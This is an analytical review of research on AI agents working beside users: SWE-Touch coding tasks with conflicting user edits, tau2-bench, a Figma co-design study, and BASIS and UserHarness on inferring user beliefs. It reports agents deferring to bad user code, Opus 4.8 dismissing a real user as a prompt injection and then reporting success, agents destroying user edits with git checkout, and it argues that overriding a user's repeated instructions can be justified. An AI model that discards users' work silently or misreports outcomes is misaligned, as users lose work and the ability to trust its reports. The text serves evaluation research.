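Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs in which a model failed, with the user's edits, a task it had solved alone. They used two separate calls to GPT-5.5 to classify each failure, without identifying the model that had produced it. The two calls gave the same main cause in 93.9% of cases, and a third call settled the rest. In 63.3% of the runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had made only some of the necessary corrections.

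The two MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the conflicting code in more than 70% of their failures. Opus 4.8 kept it in 17.2% of its failures and removed it but got the replacement wrong in 37.9%. Opus's percentages are consistent with only 29 failures, so they are rough. Among the nine models, those that more often revised or removed the conflicting code in their failed runs also tended to lose fewer points overall (rank correlation 0.80).

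Tan and colleagues interpret the MiniMax and DeepSeek results as a tendency to defer to the user. But the final code can't show whether an agent deferred. It may have read the user's lines and trusted them, read them without seeing the problem, or never looked at them again. In the published trace of the Django task, GLM 5.1 adds the correct argument to the save command, prints the file and runs tests without mentioning the early exit. Qwen3-Coder did mention it, but said the condition was "already" there, although the user's first message had described adding it, which looks like a failure of attribution. The paper counts such runs together with those in which the agent deliberately obeyed the user.

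### A user mistaken for an attacker

Opus 4.8 failed one task for nearly the opposite reason. The task concerns Django's formsets, which are groups of identical web forms. Each form can have a checkbox for deleting its entry. A site can switch the checkbox off for blank extra forms, but Django then crashes when it builds the empty template form, because it tries to compare the template's number with another number and the template has none. Working alone, Opus 4.8 solved the task with five tool calls and one edit.

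In the paired run, the simulated user inserted a second block of code further down. The block gives the template form a delete checkbox, which the form doesn't have in the correct solution. It also doesn't prevent the crash, because the faulty comparison comes first. The user told the agent that the problem was solved and asked it to keep the change.

Opus 4.8 took the message for a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker plants in a file or web page to give an agent instructions. It wrote that it would ignore the injected text and check the code itself. It then searched for the faulty comparison, found it unchanged and took this as confirmation. It called the second message another injection attempt, then reproduced the bug and wrote the correct fix. It also dismissed the third message.

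But the edit was real, and Opus 4.8 had rejected the message without removing the code. The finished file contained the model's correct fix followed by three copies of the user's block, and the template form still got its checkbox. The model's own test printed evidence of this, but it took the checkbox for the intended behaviour and reported success.

Opus 4.8 described the text as part of a command's output, and it's reasonable to be suspicious of instructions that appear there. But the model missed the user's change because it misattributed the message and then checked only one line. Running `git diff`, which lists every change since the last commit, would have shown a block that the model hadn't written. An unexplained claim that the file had changed was a reason to look at the whole change, whoever had sent the message.

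### What a passing score requires

SWE-Touch is a weak test of attribution because, in most runs, the message identifies the user as the author of the edit. The simulated user also sometimes misattributes edits, so its messages would contradict the records of an agent that tracked authorship perfectly. In the GLM 5.1 run on the Django task, the simulated user claims credit in its third message for the argument that the agent had added. In a GPT-5.5 run on the astronomy package Astropy, the simulated user describes its own edit as the agent's and suggests that the edit may be redundant.

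The silent edits come closest to testing whether agents detect the user's changes. The agent isn't told about these edits, and they appear to be made just after it has looked at the code, so what it last saw is already out of date. The agents work entirely through shell commands, without the stale-read checks that some editing tools have. An agent may notice the change if it rereads the file or looks at the diff.

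An agent can pass without noticing the user's edit, though. If it saved its fix from an old copy of the code, as in the login example, it would erase the edit without seeing it, and the run would count as a success. To measure detection, the researchers would have to record whether the agent reread the changed lines or mentioned them before overwriting them. The audit covers failed runs, so it would miss accidental successes of this kind.

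### Preserving the edit or completing the task

The reward for not reverting, which OpenAI used to train its Codex models, favours an agent that leaves the early exit in place. SWE-Touch favours one that gets rid of it. If each scheme checks only what its developers describe, the Django task would come out like this:

| What the agent does about the early exit | SWE-Touch | Reward for not reverting |
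| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves it and adds the correct fix | fail | earned |
| Removes it without telling the user and adds the fix | pass | lost |
| Saves a copy, removes it, adds the fix and tells the user | pass | lost |
| Stops and asks whether to remove it | fail | earned |

A developer would care a great deal about the difference between the second row and the third, but neither scheme measures it.

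Opus 4.8 usually removed the edits with `git checkout` or `git stash`, then rewrote the code. A stash keeps a copy of the changes it removes, but a checkout that restores a file doesn't. Losing the changes does no harm in SWE-Touch, because the user's only work in the repository is the edit that must be removed.

In the GPT-5.5 run on Astropy, the issue asked for the package to stop converting certain tables of data automatically, but the user's edit preserved the conversion for one type. After the first message, GPT-5.5 checked the working tree for local changes so that it could work "without accidentally reverting anything". It found the user's edit in the diff, decided to preserve it and planned its own changes around it. This behaviour was exemplary by the standards of OpenAI's prompting guide, but GPT-5.5 failed the task, which it had solved when working alone.

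GPT-5.5 didn't usually behave this way. In a sample of ten runs, it acted against the user's last edit in nine. The researchers balanced the sample between solved and failed runs, so this isn't a typical rate, but it is evidence against the idea that the model, as a rule, never reverts changes it didn't make. GPT-5.5 also did well on OpenAI's test for preserving users' changes, though with a different harness and perhaps a different prompt. Whether it reverts an edit may depend on whether the edit blocks the task. Testing that would require comparing edits that block the task with edits that don't, using the same harness and prompt.

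Overriding the user's edit can be the right decision. She asked for a bug to be fixed and, without realising it, made an edit that preserves the bug. If she could see the failing test, she would probably choose the fix. But she has told the agent, up to three times, to leave her code alone. To score perfectly on SWE-Touch, an agent must disregard those instructions every time and rely on its own judgment of what she wants. That judgment is always right in the benchmark, because the researchers selected edits that were wrong, but a user in an ordinary repository may know something about the code that isn't in the bug report.

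### When to ask

An agent that suspects a conflict can gather evidence before interrupting the user. It can copy the repository, remove the early exit from the copy and run a test on a second database in both versions. If the test passes only without the early exit, the agent can tell the user, "Your early exit skips every database except the default one, so the bug remains there. May I remove it?"

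This is a good moment to ask because the user has given two instructions that can't both be followed, and only she can choose between them. She has also just sent a message, so she is probably at her desk and could answer in a few seconds. The agent has less reason to ask if she has already said that the tests take priority, or has gone home and left it to finish. It could then save her version, make the fix and tell her clearly what it replaced. If her edit looks odd but doesn't affect the task, the agent can leave it alone and mention it at the end.

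SWE-Touch gives the agent little chance to ask the user about an edit. The agent can write a question, but the user's next message arrives only if the agent touches the relevant code again, and the user sends at most three messages. An agent that stopped to wait for permission would fail the task. The simulated user's instructions provide for a reply if the agent questions the edit, but they also forbid expressing any uncertainty and require the user to grow firmer with each message. GPT-4o, which plays the user, doesn't receive the test results or the reference repair, so it has little basis for changing its position.

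Agents rarely ask users questions, even when they can. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted or pushed back in about half. Guo and colleagues found that halving or doubling the penalty for asking made almost no difference to how often models asked. The models that gained most from the simulated colleague generally asked more, but they were also among the more capable, so asking may not explain all of the gain.

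Tan and colleagues suggest training agents on a mixture of helpful, incomplete, ambiguous and conflicting edits, with rewards for seeking clarification when needed. Their materials already include much of what a fairer test would require. Each task could come in two versions, one with the conflicting edit and one with the helpful edit, and the agent would pass only if it solved both and kept the helpful lines. An agent would fail if it always overrode the user, because it would lose the helpful lines, or if it always deferred, because it couldn't solve the task with the conflicting edit in place. If the simulated user could look at a failing test and agree to remove the edit, an agent that asks could pass both versions.

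## Users who act while the agent acts: τ²-bench and a study of shared design work

A coding agent can usually finish its task without the user's help, and in SWE-Touch the user's edits only hinder it, but a customer-support agent often depends on the user. For example, only the customer can turn off airplane mode on his phone, so the agent has to ask him to do it and then find out whether he did.

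Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built *τ²-Bench* around such cases. Most of them work at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. In the earlier τ-bench, the simulated customer could only talk. τ²-bench keeps the old airline and retail tasks and adds tasks for a telephone company, where the customer also has tools. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. The customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone, half for reading its status and half for changing it.

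### A customer with his own controls

The formal model is a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, a version of the stochastic game described earlier in which each party sees only part of the state and both share one reward. The state consists of the company's records, the phone, and a history of everything the agent and customer have done and said. The agent's tools work on the records and the customer's tools work on the phone, but the records and phone are linked. For example, when the agent enables roaming on the customer's line, the phone can connect abroad.

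In each turn of τ²-bench, either the agent or the user acts, by using a tool or sending a message. Only the party that used a tool sees its result, and a message goes only to the other party. The reward depends on the final state. In the telecom tasks, a program checks facts about that state, such as whether the phone has service.

One task starts with two faults: the phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The customer, John Smith, knows only that his phone has shown "No Service" for hours. GPT-4.1 plays him. In the published run, the conversation goes like this:

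1. John reports the fault and gives his phone number. The agent looks up his account.
2. The agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he has any signal. John's status check shows that airplane mode is on and that the SIM card is invalid, but he mentions only airplane mode and the missing signal.
3. The agent asks him to switch airplane mode off. He does, and reports that there is still no signal.
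4. The agent asks him to check the SIM card. He reports that the phone doesn't recognise it.
5. The agent asks him to take the card out and put it back. The signal returns, and he tells the agent.

The agent never sees the phone. In step 2, it learned about only one of the two faults John had in front of him.

Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and direct control of the phone. On John's task, a single status check showed the agent both faults, and it needed three more tool calls to finish.

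In June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks when it had to guide a customer, o4-mini solved 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, where the customer only talks. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower when guiding a customer than when working alone, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower, which implies that they solved about 52% and 67% alone. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are a critical bottleneck.

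Some of the gap probably has other causes. Two people checked 50 of the telecom conversations and found three in which the simulated customer made an error that ruled out success. Such errors can't happen without a customer, so they could explain up to 6 of GPT-4.1's 18 points. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, though. From the start, the written summary also gives the agent the criteria for success, which a customer may never mention.

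Some of the difficulty came from the tasks themselves, not from coordination. When the agent received the complete list of correct steps and only had to lead the customer through them, both models did better, and o4-mini improved more. With a customer involved, the models almost always failed tasks that required more than seven actions, but they also did badly on long tasks when they worked alone.

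The customers differed in skill. Some tasks had a 41-year-old office administrator who handles a phone easily, some had a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and volunteers no information, and some had a customer with no description. The agents did better with the administrator than with the librarian, but they did no better with the undescribed customers than with the librarian, and sometimes worse. Each task had only one of these customers, assigned at random, so differences between the tasks may have contributed to both results.

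### From 34% to 99%

Today's models solve nearly all the telecom tasks. OpenAI reports a score of 98.0% for GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. In the independent results on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, two models are tied for first at 99.1%. One of them, JT-35B-Flash, is probably fairly small, judging by its name.

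Small differences between such scores mean little, because testers set up the test differently. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on model training, used Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 to simulate the customer and left out episodes that crashed. A more capable customer model may report the phone's state more fully, which would make the agent's job easier.

In March 2026, Sierra also released a revised version of the tasks, described in *τ³-Bench*, with corrections from outside contributors. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Sierra lists telecom among the corrected parts, but *MAD-OPD* says the release it used contains the original telecom tasks, so two published scores may be based on different sets of tasks.

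A score of 99% shows that an agent can keep up with a user who acts only at its request. John's instructions are to use a tool only when the agent requests it, to do one thing at a time, and never to invent a result. Any change to the phone is therefore one the agent asked for, and John normally reports what happened in his next message. The agent doesn't need to detect unexpected changes or work out who made them. It also has a policy document that often lists the troubleshooting steps in order, so it can ask about each setting in turn. Doing this over a long conversation requires remembering what John has reported, which is only a small part of tracking user state.

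A small change to John's instructions would make the test harder. While the agent looks up his account after step 2, John could turn airplane mode off without being asked and not mention it. The phone's airplane mode tool toggles the current setting. If the agent relied on John's earlier answer, it would ask him to turn airplane mode off, and if he used the tool without looking at the setting, he would turn it back on. The agent could avoid this by keeping in mind that John can act on his own and asking him to check the setting first.

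The scoring would also miss some damage. In John's task, the final check covers only whether the phone has service. If the agent had him switch off mobile data and never asked him to turn it back on, he would end the call with a signal but no internet, and the agent would presumably still pass.

Sierra's revision includes a voice version in which the simulated customer does act at awkward moments. He talks over background noise, interrupts when he has heard enough, and speaks up if the agent hesitates. Voice agents completed 26–38% of the tasks under these conditions and 31–51% with clean audio and no interruptions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. *τ-Voice*, the paper on this version, traces 79–90% of the failures to the agents' own behaviour. Most often, though, an agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't verify the customer, so the low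 scores mainly reflect mishearing and don't show how well an agent copes when a customer changes something without being asked.

### Designers editing beside an agent

Real users do many things without being asked. Son and colleagues, mostly at the Korean university KAIST, watched professional designers work alongside an agent in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps on a shared canvas. The agent built parts of a page one visible step at a time, and the designers could edit anything while it worked.

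In the first study, ten designers gave the agent spoken instructions. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had 38 tools for tasks such as drawing a rectangle or changing a font. After each round of actions, it compared the canvas before and after to judge whether its plan was complete. This comparison didn't separate the designer's changes from the agent's, and the agent sometimes misinterpreted or reverted what the designer had just done. The mechanism resembles the side-effect penalties in the gridworlds, except that the agent judges the canvas against its plan instead of the starting state. For example, if the plan calls for a blue button and the designer has made it green, the canvas looks unfinished to the agent.

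Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent was running. Several others were already reluctant to intervene because of other agents they had used. Ordinary logs may therefore show few conflicts between users and agents only because users have learned not to intervene.

For the second study, the researchers built Cleo, which tries to tell the two writers apart. It works in a loop:

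1. When the designer calls it, Cleo compares the canvas with the way it looked at the end of its last turn. It credits every difference to the designer.
2. It chooses tools and acts.
3. It compares the canvas again and subtracts what its own tools reported doing. It credits the rest to the designer.
4. It keeps its plan unless the designer's actions clearly conflict with the overall goal.
5. It checks what remains of the plan and starts another round, up to ten in all.

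The software supplies the records for these comparisons, but a language model interprets them. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model could tell the two writers' changes apart without those records.

The subtraction in step 3 attributes changes by elimination, so it fails when there is a third source of changes, such as a second designer or Figma's automatic layout, which moves elements when their neighbours change. Cleo also receives detailed data only about the top-level elements on the canvas, so it has to find changes deeper inside them partly by comparing pictures.

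Twelve designers, with an average of 4.2 years of professional experience, used Cleo for two tasks. In one, they designed the missing section of a web portfolio to match the rest. In the other, they designed a page for a start-up from scratch. After a day's break, they watched recordings of themselves and explained what they had been doing and why. The researchers then sorted everything the designers had done while the agent was working, across 255 turns. A turn is the agent's complete response to one request.

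A turn could fall into more than one category. The designers watched the agent in 70.20% of the turns, and in 69.41% they left it alone while they did something else. They gave it new spoken instructions in 26.67% and stopped it in 7.06%. In 33.73%, or 86 turns, they worked on the canvas alongside it or reused its unfinished work.

### Five ways of joining in

Son and colleagues divide these concurrent actions into five patterns. They don't report how often each occurred or how often Cleo responded correctly, but they publish Cleo's prompts, which show how they intended it to respond. In the following invented examples, the agent is building a page with a header, three price cards and a footer.

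In *in-situ co-editing*, the agent and the designer work on the same thing at once. For example, the agent fills in the first price card while the designer adjusts the spacing inside it. Cleo is prompted to keep the designer's spacing and continue. The first version of the agent might have restored the old spacing.

In *opportunistic takeover*, the designer does one of the agent's remaining tasks. For example, while the agent works on the cards, she builds the footer, which was next in its plan. Cleo should cross the footer off and do only what is left. An agent that left her footer alone but didn't recognize it as the one in its plan would build a second one underneath.

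The designer can also show the agent what she wants, for example by rounding the corners of one button so that the agent will round the others. Son and colleagues call this *demonstration-based steering* and found that many designers preferred it to describing fine visual details in words. But Cleo is prompted not to change its plan for minor modifications or styling, so it will probably keep her change without rounding the other buttons.

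In the last two patterns, the designer copies some or all of the agent's unfinished work to use separately. With *intermediate result appropriation*, she copies one finished price card into a page of her own while the agent makes the other two. With *artifact takeover*, she duplicates the whole half-built page and works on the duplicate herself. In both cases, Cleo should leave her copy alone and carry on with the original. An agent that didn't know she had made the copy could mistake it for an accidental duplicate and delete it.

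The designers' reasons for intervening suggest that an agent shouldn't treat every edit as a complaint. The researchers identified six triggers for intervening, three of which led only to concurrent actions. The most common of these three, wanting to see or use a result early, occurred in 37 turns (14.51% of all turns), so in at least 37 of the 86 concurrent turns, designers acted for a reason other than a mistake by the agent. Designers also acted to refine details or because seeing the unfinished page gave them an idea. They intervened when the agent had misunderstood the task or was doing it badly too, but they often did so with words or by stopping the agent.

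### One rounded button, four meanings

Suppose that the agent has made ten square buttons and the designer rounds the corners of one. Figma stores the same new value whatever she meant by it, but the right response differs:

| What she may mean | What the agent should do | Evidence for this meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction: this button was wrong | keep it round and leave the other nine | the button has a special role, or its neighbours already have round corners |
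| Parallel work: she is trying something out | leave it alone and don't build on it | she is working in a copy, away from the agent's page |
| Task sharing: she is doing some of the rounding that the agent had planned | round only the buttons she hasn't done | rounding was the next step in the agent's plan |
| Demonstration: all the buttons should look like this | round the other nine | the buttons are all of one kind, and she stops after one and watches the agent |

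Cleo's records can show that the user made the change, but interpreting it requires evidence beyond the button itself. Son and colleagues suggest that an agent should consider which object or subtask the user is working on, what has changed, which part of the canvas she is looking at, and how her cursor moves. They warn that watching the agent for a long time doesn't by itself mean that she wants to intervene. The designers in their study watched for several reasons, such as learning what the agent could do or timing their own work to fit with it.

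The agent may learn more from her next action than from anything it can observe at the moment of the edit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent considers it equally likely that she is giving a demonstration and that she intends to round all ten buttons herself. Suppose also that she would go on to round a second button with probability 0.1 if she is demonstrating and 0.8 if she is doing the whole job. Once she rounds the second button, the odds are 8 to 1 that she is doing the whole job, and the agent should stay away from the buttons. The agent usually loses nothing by working on the footer for a few seconds while it waits to see what she does.

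Taking a correction for a demonstration is also the worse mistake, because the agent then changes nine buttons that she wanted square, whereas taking a demonstration for a correction only means she has to say one more sentence. That is a reason for the agent to keep her change and ask, "Shall I round the other nine as well?" The designers suggested another way to remove the doubt: letting the user move the small figure that marks the agent's position on the canvas. Placing it beside a button would mean "work on this with me", and moving it away would mean "work somewhere else".

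A different approach is to prevent agents from editing shared work. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, gave 14 teams (30 people) a text editor in which AI agents could add comments but not change the text. They chose this design partly because earlier research on group writing had found that people attach social meaning to edits and may read them as criticism. The teams fitted the agents into their existing habits of authorship and control and didn't treat them as team members. Agents limited to comments can't overwrite anyone's paragraph, but a designer who wants ten round buttons would have to round them all herself.

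### A scripted customer and twelve designers

τ²-bench gives clear answers to narrow questions. Each task has a checkable outcome, the researchers ran it four times, and they could remove the customer and measure the difference. A run through all the airline, retail and telecom tasks cost about $40. But the designers of the benchmark decided in advance what the user would do. They deliberately constrained his behaviour so that he would make fewer mistakes, and in doing so they removed the unrequested actions that make real users hard to follow.

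The Figma study captured such actions, but it can't show how well an agent interprets them, because nobody scored Cleo's interpretations against the designers' intentions. Designers intervened more freely with Cleo than with the first version, but this may not be due to the new modules, because Cleo also had a stop button and accepted spoken instructions in the middle of a task, and different people used it on different tasks. A proper comparison would have the same designers use Cleo with its attribution module on in one session and off in another.

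The 33.73% figure comes from twelve experienced designers working with an agent slow enough to watch, in a system built to encourage intervention. A turn counts once, whether the designer made one edit or twenty. Each designer contributed between 12 and 33 turns, so those with more turns influence the figure more. Son and colleagues expect some reasons for intervening to fade as agents become faster and more accurate. For example, an agent that finishes a page in two seconds leaves a designer no time to build the footer first.

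The designers' explanations are also limited as evidence, because the designers gave them at least a day later, when they knew how each turn had ended. A designer who rounded a button out of habit may watch the recording and decide that she was demonstrating something. Still, only the person who made an edit can say what she meant by it, and the recordings probably helped by showing each action in its setting. The interviews would be better evidence if some designers had also stated their intentions as they acted.

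Combining the two methods could make up for what each lacks. Researchers could record designers' edits, ask for the reason on the spot, and replay the edits to an agent up to that moment. The agent would then have to leave the other buttons alone, round them too, or ask, and the designer's stated reason would determine which choice was right. As in the proposed tests of the Codex models, some pairs of recordings should differ only in the designer's reason and in the evidence of it on the canvas or in the conversation. If there is no such evidence, the right choice would be to ask.

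## BASIS and UserHarness: whether agents infer what a user believes

The developer from the login example sees the session length in `config.py`. The agent then moves that setting to a new file, `settings.py`, and mentions this halfway through a long summary. Later, she writes, "Set the session length in `config.py` to 30." Her request makes sense only if the setting is still where she last saw it. An agent that follows it literally adds a line that the program never reads, and sessions still end after five minutes.

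With a complete record of everyone's edits, the agent could tell who moved the setting and when, but not that she had missed the move. To know that, the agent has to represent her belief separately from the actual state of the folder. Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*, which means representing another's beliefs, goals and knowledge as different from one's own. They often test it with a false-belief story. Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Where will Anna look first? Anyone who answers "the shelf" has given the keys' actual location instead of where Anna thinks they are.

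Language models do well on static tests of this kind, but the developer needs an agent that takes her belief into account when it acts, rather than one that can describe it. *SimpleToM* (2024), a collection of short everyday stories, tests explicit theory of mind (identifying what somebody believes) separately from applied theory of mind (using that to predict or judge what they do).

Models can be much better at identifying a character's mental state than at predicting the character's behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small open models on these stories. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. With two possible answers, guessing would give about 50%, so the model was mostly predicting that people would act on facts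 they didn't have. Reminding the model of the mental state raised its score to 63.2%. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the gap between the two abilities was never more than 8.5 points, so its size depends heavily on the questions.

### A user with the wrong diagnosis

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on requests from mistaken users. To find out how common such requests are, the researchers had software engineers read 100 logged coding sessions from SWE-chat. In 47, the user's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. The agent carried out 22 of these instructions. In 16 cases it asked a question but stayed within the user's mistaken framing, and in 9 it recognised the problem and dealt with it. The figure of 47 overstates how often users are wrong, because 24 of the instructions were only incomplete. The researchers also picked sessions of more than eight turns,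 which probably have more problems than usual.

The benchmark has 390 tasks in software engineering, personal preferences, culture and education. The researchers took the facts of each case and a profile of the user from existing datasets. A language model then wrote what the user has observed, believes and asks for, so that the belief fits the observation but not the facts. It also wrote ten turns of history in which the user keeps acting on that belief. GPT-5.2 rated the results, and the researchers discarded tasks that still scored below 4 out of 5 after five rounds of revision.

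One of the software tasks concerns Django's `dbshell` command, which opens a database through a separate program called `psql`:

- **Observation:** The website connects to the database, but `dbshell` fails with an error about a missing client certificate.
- **Belief:** `dbshell` looks for the certificate files in the wrong folder, because the settings give relative paths.
- **Request:** Make `dbshell` convert the paths to absolute ones.
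- **Actual state:** `dbshell` never passes the certificate settings to `psql`.

The tested model sees only the observation, the request and sometimes part of the history. If it does what the user asks, it corrects the paths in settings that `psql` never receives, so the error remains.

Ruan and colleagues show two answers to this task from the small model Qwen3-8B, one before and one after they trained it on similar tasks. Both correctly describe the user's belief. The untrained model then adopts the belief as its own diagnosis, claims without evidence that `dbshell` runs in a different folder, and recommends absolute paths. The trained model recommends passing the certificate settings to `psql`. The researchers picked these answers from five runs because they contrast clearly, so they don't show how often this difference occurs.

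The model Qwen3.8-27B scores each answer against three checklists of yes-or-no criteria written for that task, one each for the user's belief, the user's profile and the solution. Each score is the percentage of criteria that the answer meets. In a sample of 300 answers, the judge agreed with human raters 83–87% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B is also one of the models under test, so it could favour its own answers, although it doesn't rank first.

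In the *separate* condition, the model describes the belief in one call and proposes a solution in another, without seeing its own description. In the *guided* condition, one prompt tells it to infer the user's belief and profile and use them in the solution. These are the results for software engineering:

| Model | Belief, separate | Solution, separate | Solution, guided | Solution, guided, with 10 turns |
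| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 24.0 | 39.3 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.9 | 20.3 | 28.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.4 | 48.8 | 52.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.2 | 20.8 | 27.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.5 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 34.7 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 24.5 |

The scores in the first two columns come from different checklists. The difference between them may mean that the models have knowledge they don't use, or only that the checklist for the solution is harder. The error message alone isn't enough to be sure why `dbshell` fails.

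Comparing the second column with the third is fairer, because the model has the same information about the case in both. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 13.0 points on average across the four domains, and Qwen3.8-27B gained 11.6. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained about five points each, though Claude Sonnet 5 got worse on the preference tasks. More reasoning in general explains little of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain. It averaged 24.4 without either instruction, 26.0 when told to think step by step, and 37.5 when told to consider the user's mind.

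However, telling a model to work out what the user believes also hints that the belief may be wrong. The user's belief is always wrong in BASIS, so a model that distrusted every user would not score any lower. To penalize such a model, the benchmark would need matching tasks in which the user is right, such as a version of the `dbshell` task where the paths really are the problem and the model should just convert them.

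The history helped most. Ten turns of it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's guided solution score in software engineering by 29 points but its belief score by only 10, so the history probably didn't help mainly by revealing what the user thought. The turns also show the user's attempts failing, which helps to rule out the user's diagnosis.

### UserHarness and the rules of belief

BASIS leaves the reasoning about beliefs to the model. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, put much of it in the surrounding software. They were trying to prevent what they call perspective leakage, in which a model that has read the whole story answers as though the character had read it too. Their harness makes the model reconstruct four things at each step $t$: the state of the world $E_t$, what the user $u$ could observe of it, what the user then believed, and what the user did:

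$$O_t = \Omega(E_t, u), \qquad B_t = \Gamma(B_{t-1}, O_t), \qquad A_t = \pi(G, B_t)$$

The function $\Omega$ picks out the part of the world that the user can see, $\Gamma$ updates the earlier belief with that observation, and $\pi$ gives the action that follows from the belief and the user's goal $G$. The true state affects the belief only through the observation. A change that the user doesn't see leaves the old belief in place. Applied to the developer's morning, the method would give this:

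| Time | Actual location of the setting | What she observes | Where she believes it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | `config.py` | the open file | `config.py` |
| 11:00 | `settings.py` | nothing | `config.py` |
| 12:00 | `settings.py` | nothing new | `config.py` |

The last row explains her request. The agent should change the value in `settings.py`.

Qian and colleagues tested the harness on 15,900 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, which cover moved objects, nested beliefs (what one person thinks another thinks), household goals, and whether a speaker means to help or hinder. The scores below are averages that weight each benchmark equally. The middle column shows scores for a prompt that describes the same concepts and rules but leaves the model to track everything in its own text.

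| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with the rules | UserHarness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7 | 37.6 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8 | 50.4 | 95.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 | 79.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 95.6 |

The highest score was 95.9, with Claude Opus. The harness nearly eliminated the score difference between a small 2024 model and GPT-5.4, which suggests that the scores depended mostly on the harness.

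The ablations support this. A version that replaces the language model with fixed rules for parsing the stories and deriving the answers scored 75.6 overall. It scored only 6.8 on BigToM, whose stories describe everyday causes and effects in varied language, but averaged 92.9 on the other four benchmarks, compared with 95.2 for the full system with Qwen3-32B. Letting the language models override the harness's answers lowered accuracy for every model tested, because many of the overridden answers were correct.

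The researchers refined the rules-only version using the test questions, though not the answers, which gives it an advantage it wouldn't have elsewhere. They conclude that some of these benchmarks may overestimate how much theory of mind a model has. The rules-only version answered every ToMi question correctly without a language model, so a model's high score on ToMi is weak evidence of theory of mind.

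For a working agent, the hard part is $\Omega$. In the stories, a character who leaves the room misses what happens next. The table above assumes that the developer observed nothing at eleven, but she received the agent's summary. Under the rules of UserHarness, a message updates the beliefs of everyone who receives it, so she would know about the move. A real developer may have stopped reading after the first paragraph and missed it. The characters also never ask the model for anything, so UserHarness tests whether a model can infer a belief, but not whether it knows what to do about it.

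### Keeping up with a team

Beliefs also change as people work, so an agent has to keep updating its estimate of them. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used recordings of pairs of people searching a building, in which a director with an incomplete map guided a searcher through the rooms by voice. After each of 1,142 utterances in six conversations, three language models labeled what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Two people did the same from the transcripts, then again with video, and the labels made with video served as the correct answers.

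An automated comparison found about 1,250 discrepancies each for o3-mini and Gemma, about 1,600 for the people working from transcripts, and about 3,400 for Claude Sonnet 4. The people added 233 beliefs that had no support in the correct version, while Claude Sonnet 4 added 1,510. The models' errors clustered where speakers referred to places or stumbled over their words.

These counts don't support a ranking, because each model judged its own notes while Claude Sonnet 4 judged the people's. In one conversation the researchers checked by hand, only 52% of the discrepancies Claude reported in the people's notes were real, compared with 88% of those o3-mini reported in its own. The more reliable finding is that the people also made many errors without the video. An agent that reads only the chat lacks the video too. The models are also old by now, since o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both date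 from the first half of 2025.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on tasks that require teamwork. Two to four agents share a simulated house. Each has private information, can't enter some of the rooms and may send only a few messages. After each run, the researchers ask the agents what their partners know. On the hard tasks, the seven models answered 45.0% of these questions correctly on average but completed only 3–8% of the tasks, and none completed the same task in all three runs. In one failure, an agent knew the right cabinet but told its partners only after they had put the object on another one. The researchers had kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had full information, so the household chores themselves weren't the obstacle.

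The hard tasks, however, came from a generator that worked mostly from examples that current models had failed, so low scores were to be expected. On the standard tasks, the gap closes or reverses. Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of them and answered 27.5% of the belief questions, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. So models don't always know more about their partners than they act on. Some apparently act well on a partner's situation but can't describe it afterwards.

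### Patterns in text, or a model of the user

These scores do not prove that the models keep track of anyone's beliefs. Stories about moved objects are common in training data, and so are forum threads in which the questioner has misdiagnosed the problem. A model could have learned that such threads usually end with "actually, the cause is something else" and do fairly well on BASIS without representing the particular user at all.

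As a control, Ruan and colleagues gave models either the correct description of the user's belief and profile or one taken from a different task. The correct description generally improved the solutions, and the wrong one made them worse on average for every model. The models therefore use such a description when given one. The control doesn't show that they form and keep one unprompted, and a misleading description would probably also hurt a model that only matches patterns.

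Some evidence comes from inside the networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that language models represent beliefs as distinct from reality, and that these representations can causally affect how they answer questions about beliefs. It calls the connection to planning brittle and often dependent on explicit activation. This fits the behavioural results well, since Llama did better with a reminder and GPT-5.6 Sol did better with a guided prompt. If that is right, the sceptic is wrong to say that models have no such representations, but a user can't count on them influencing the agent when it edits her file.

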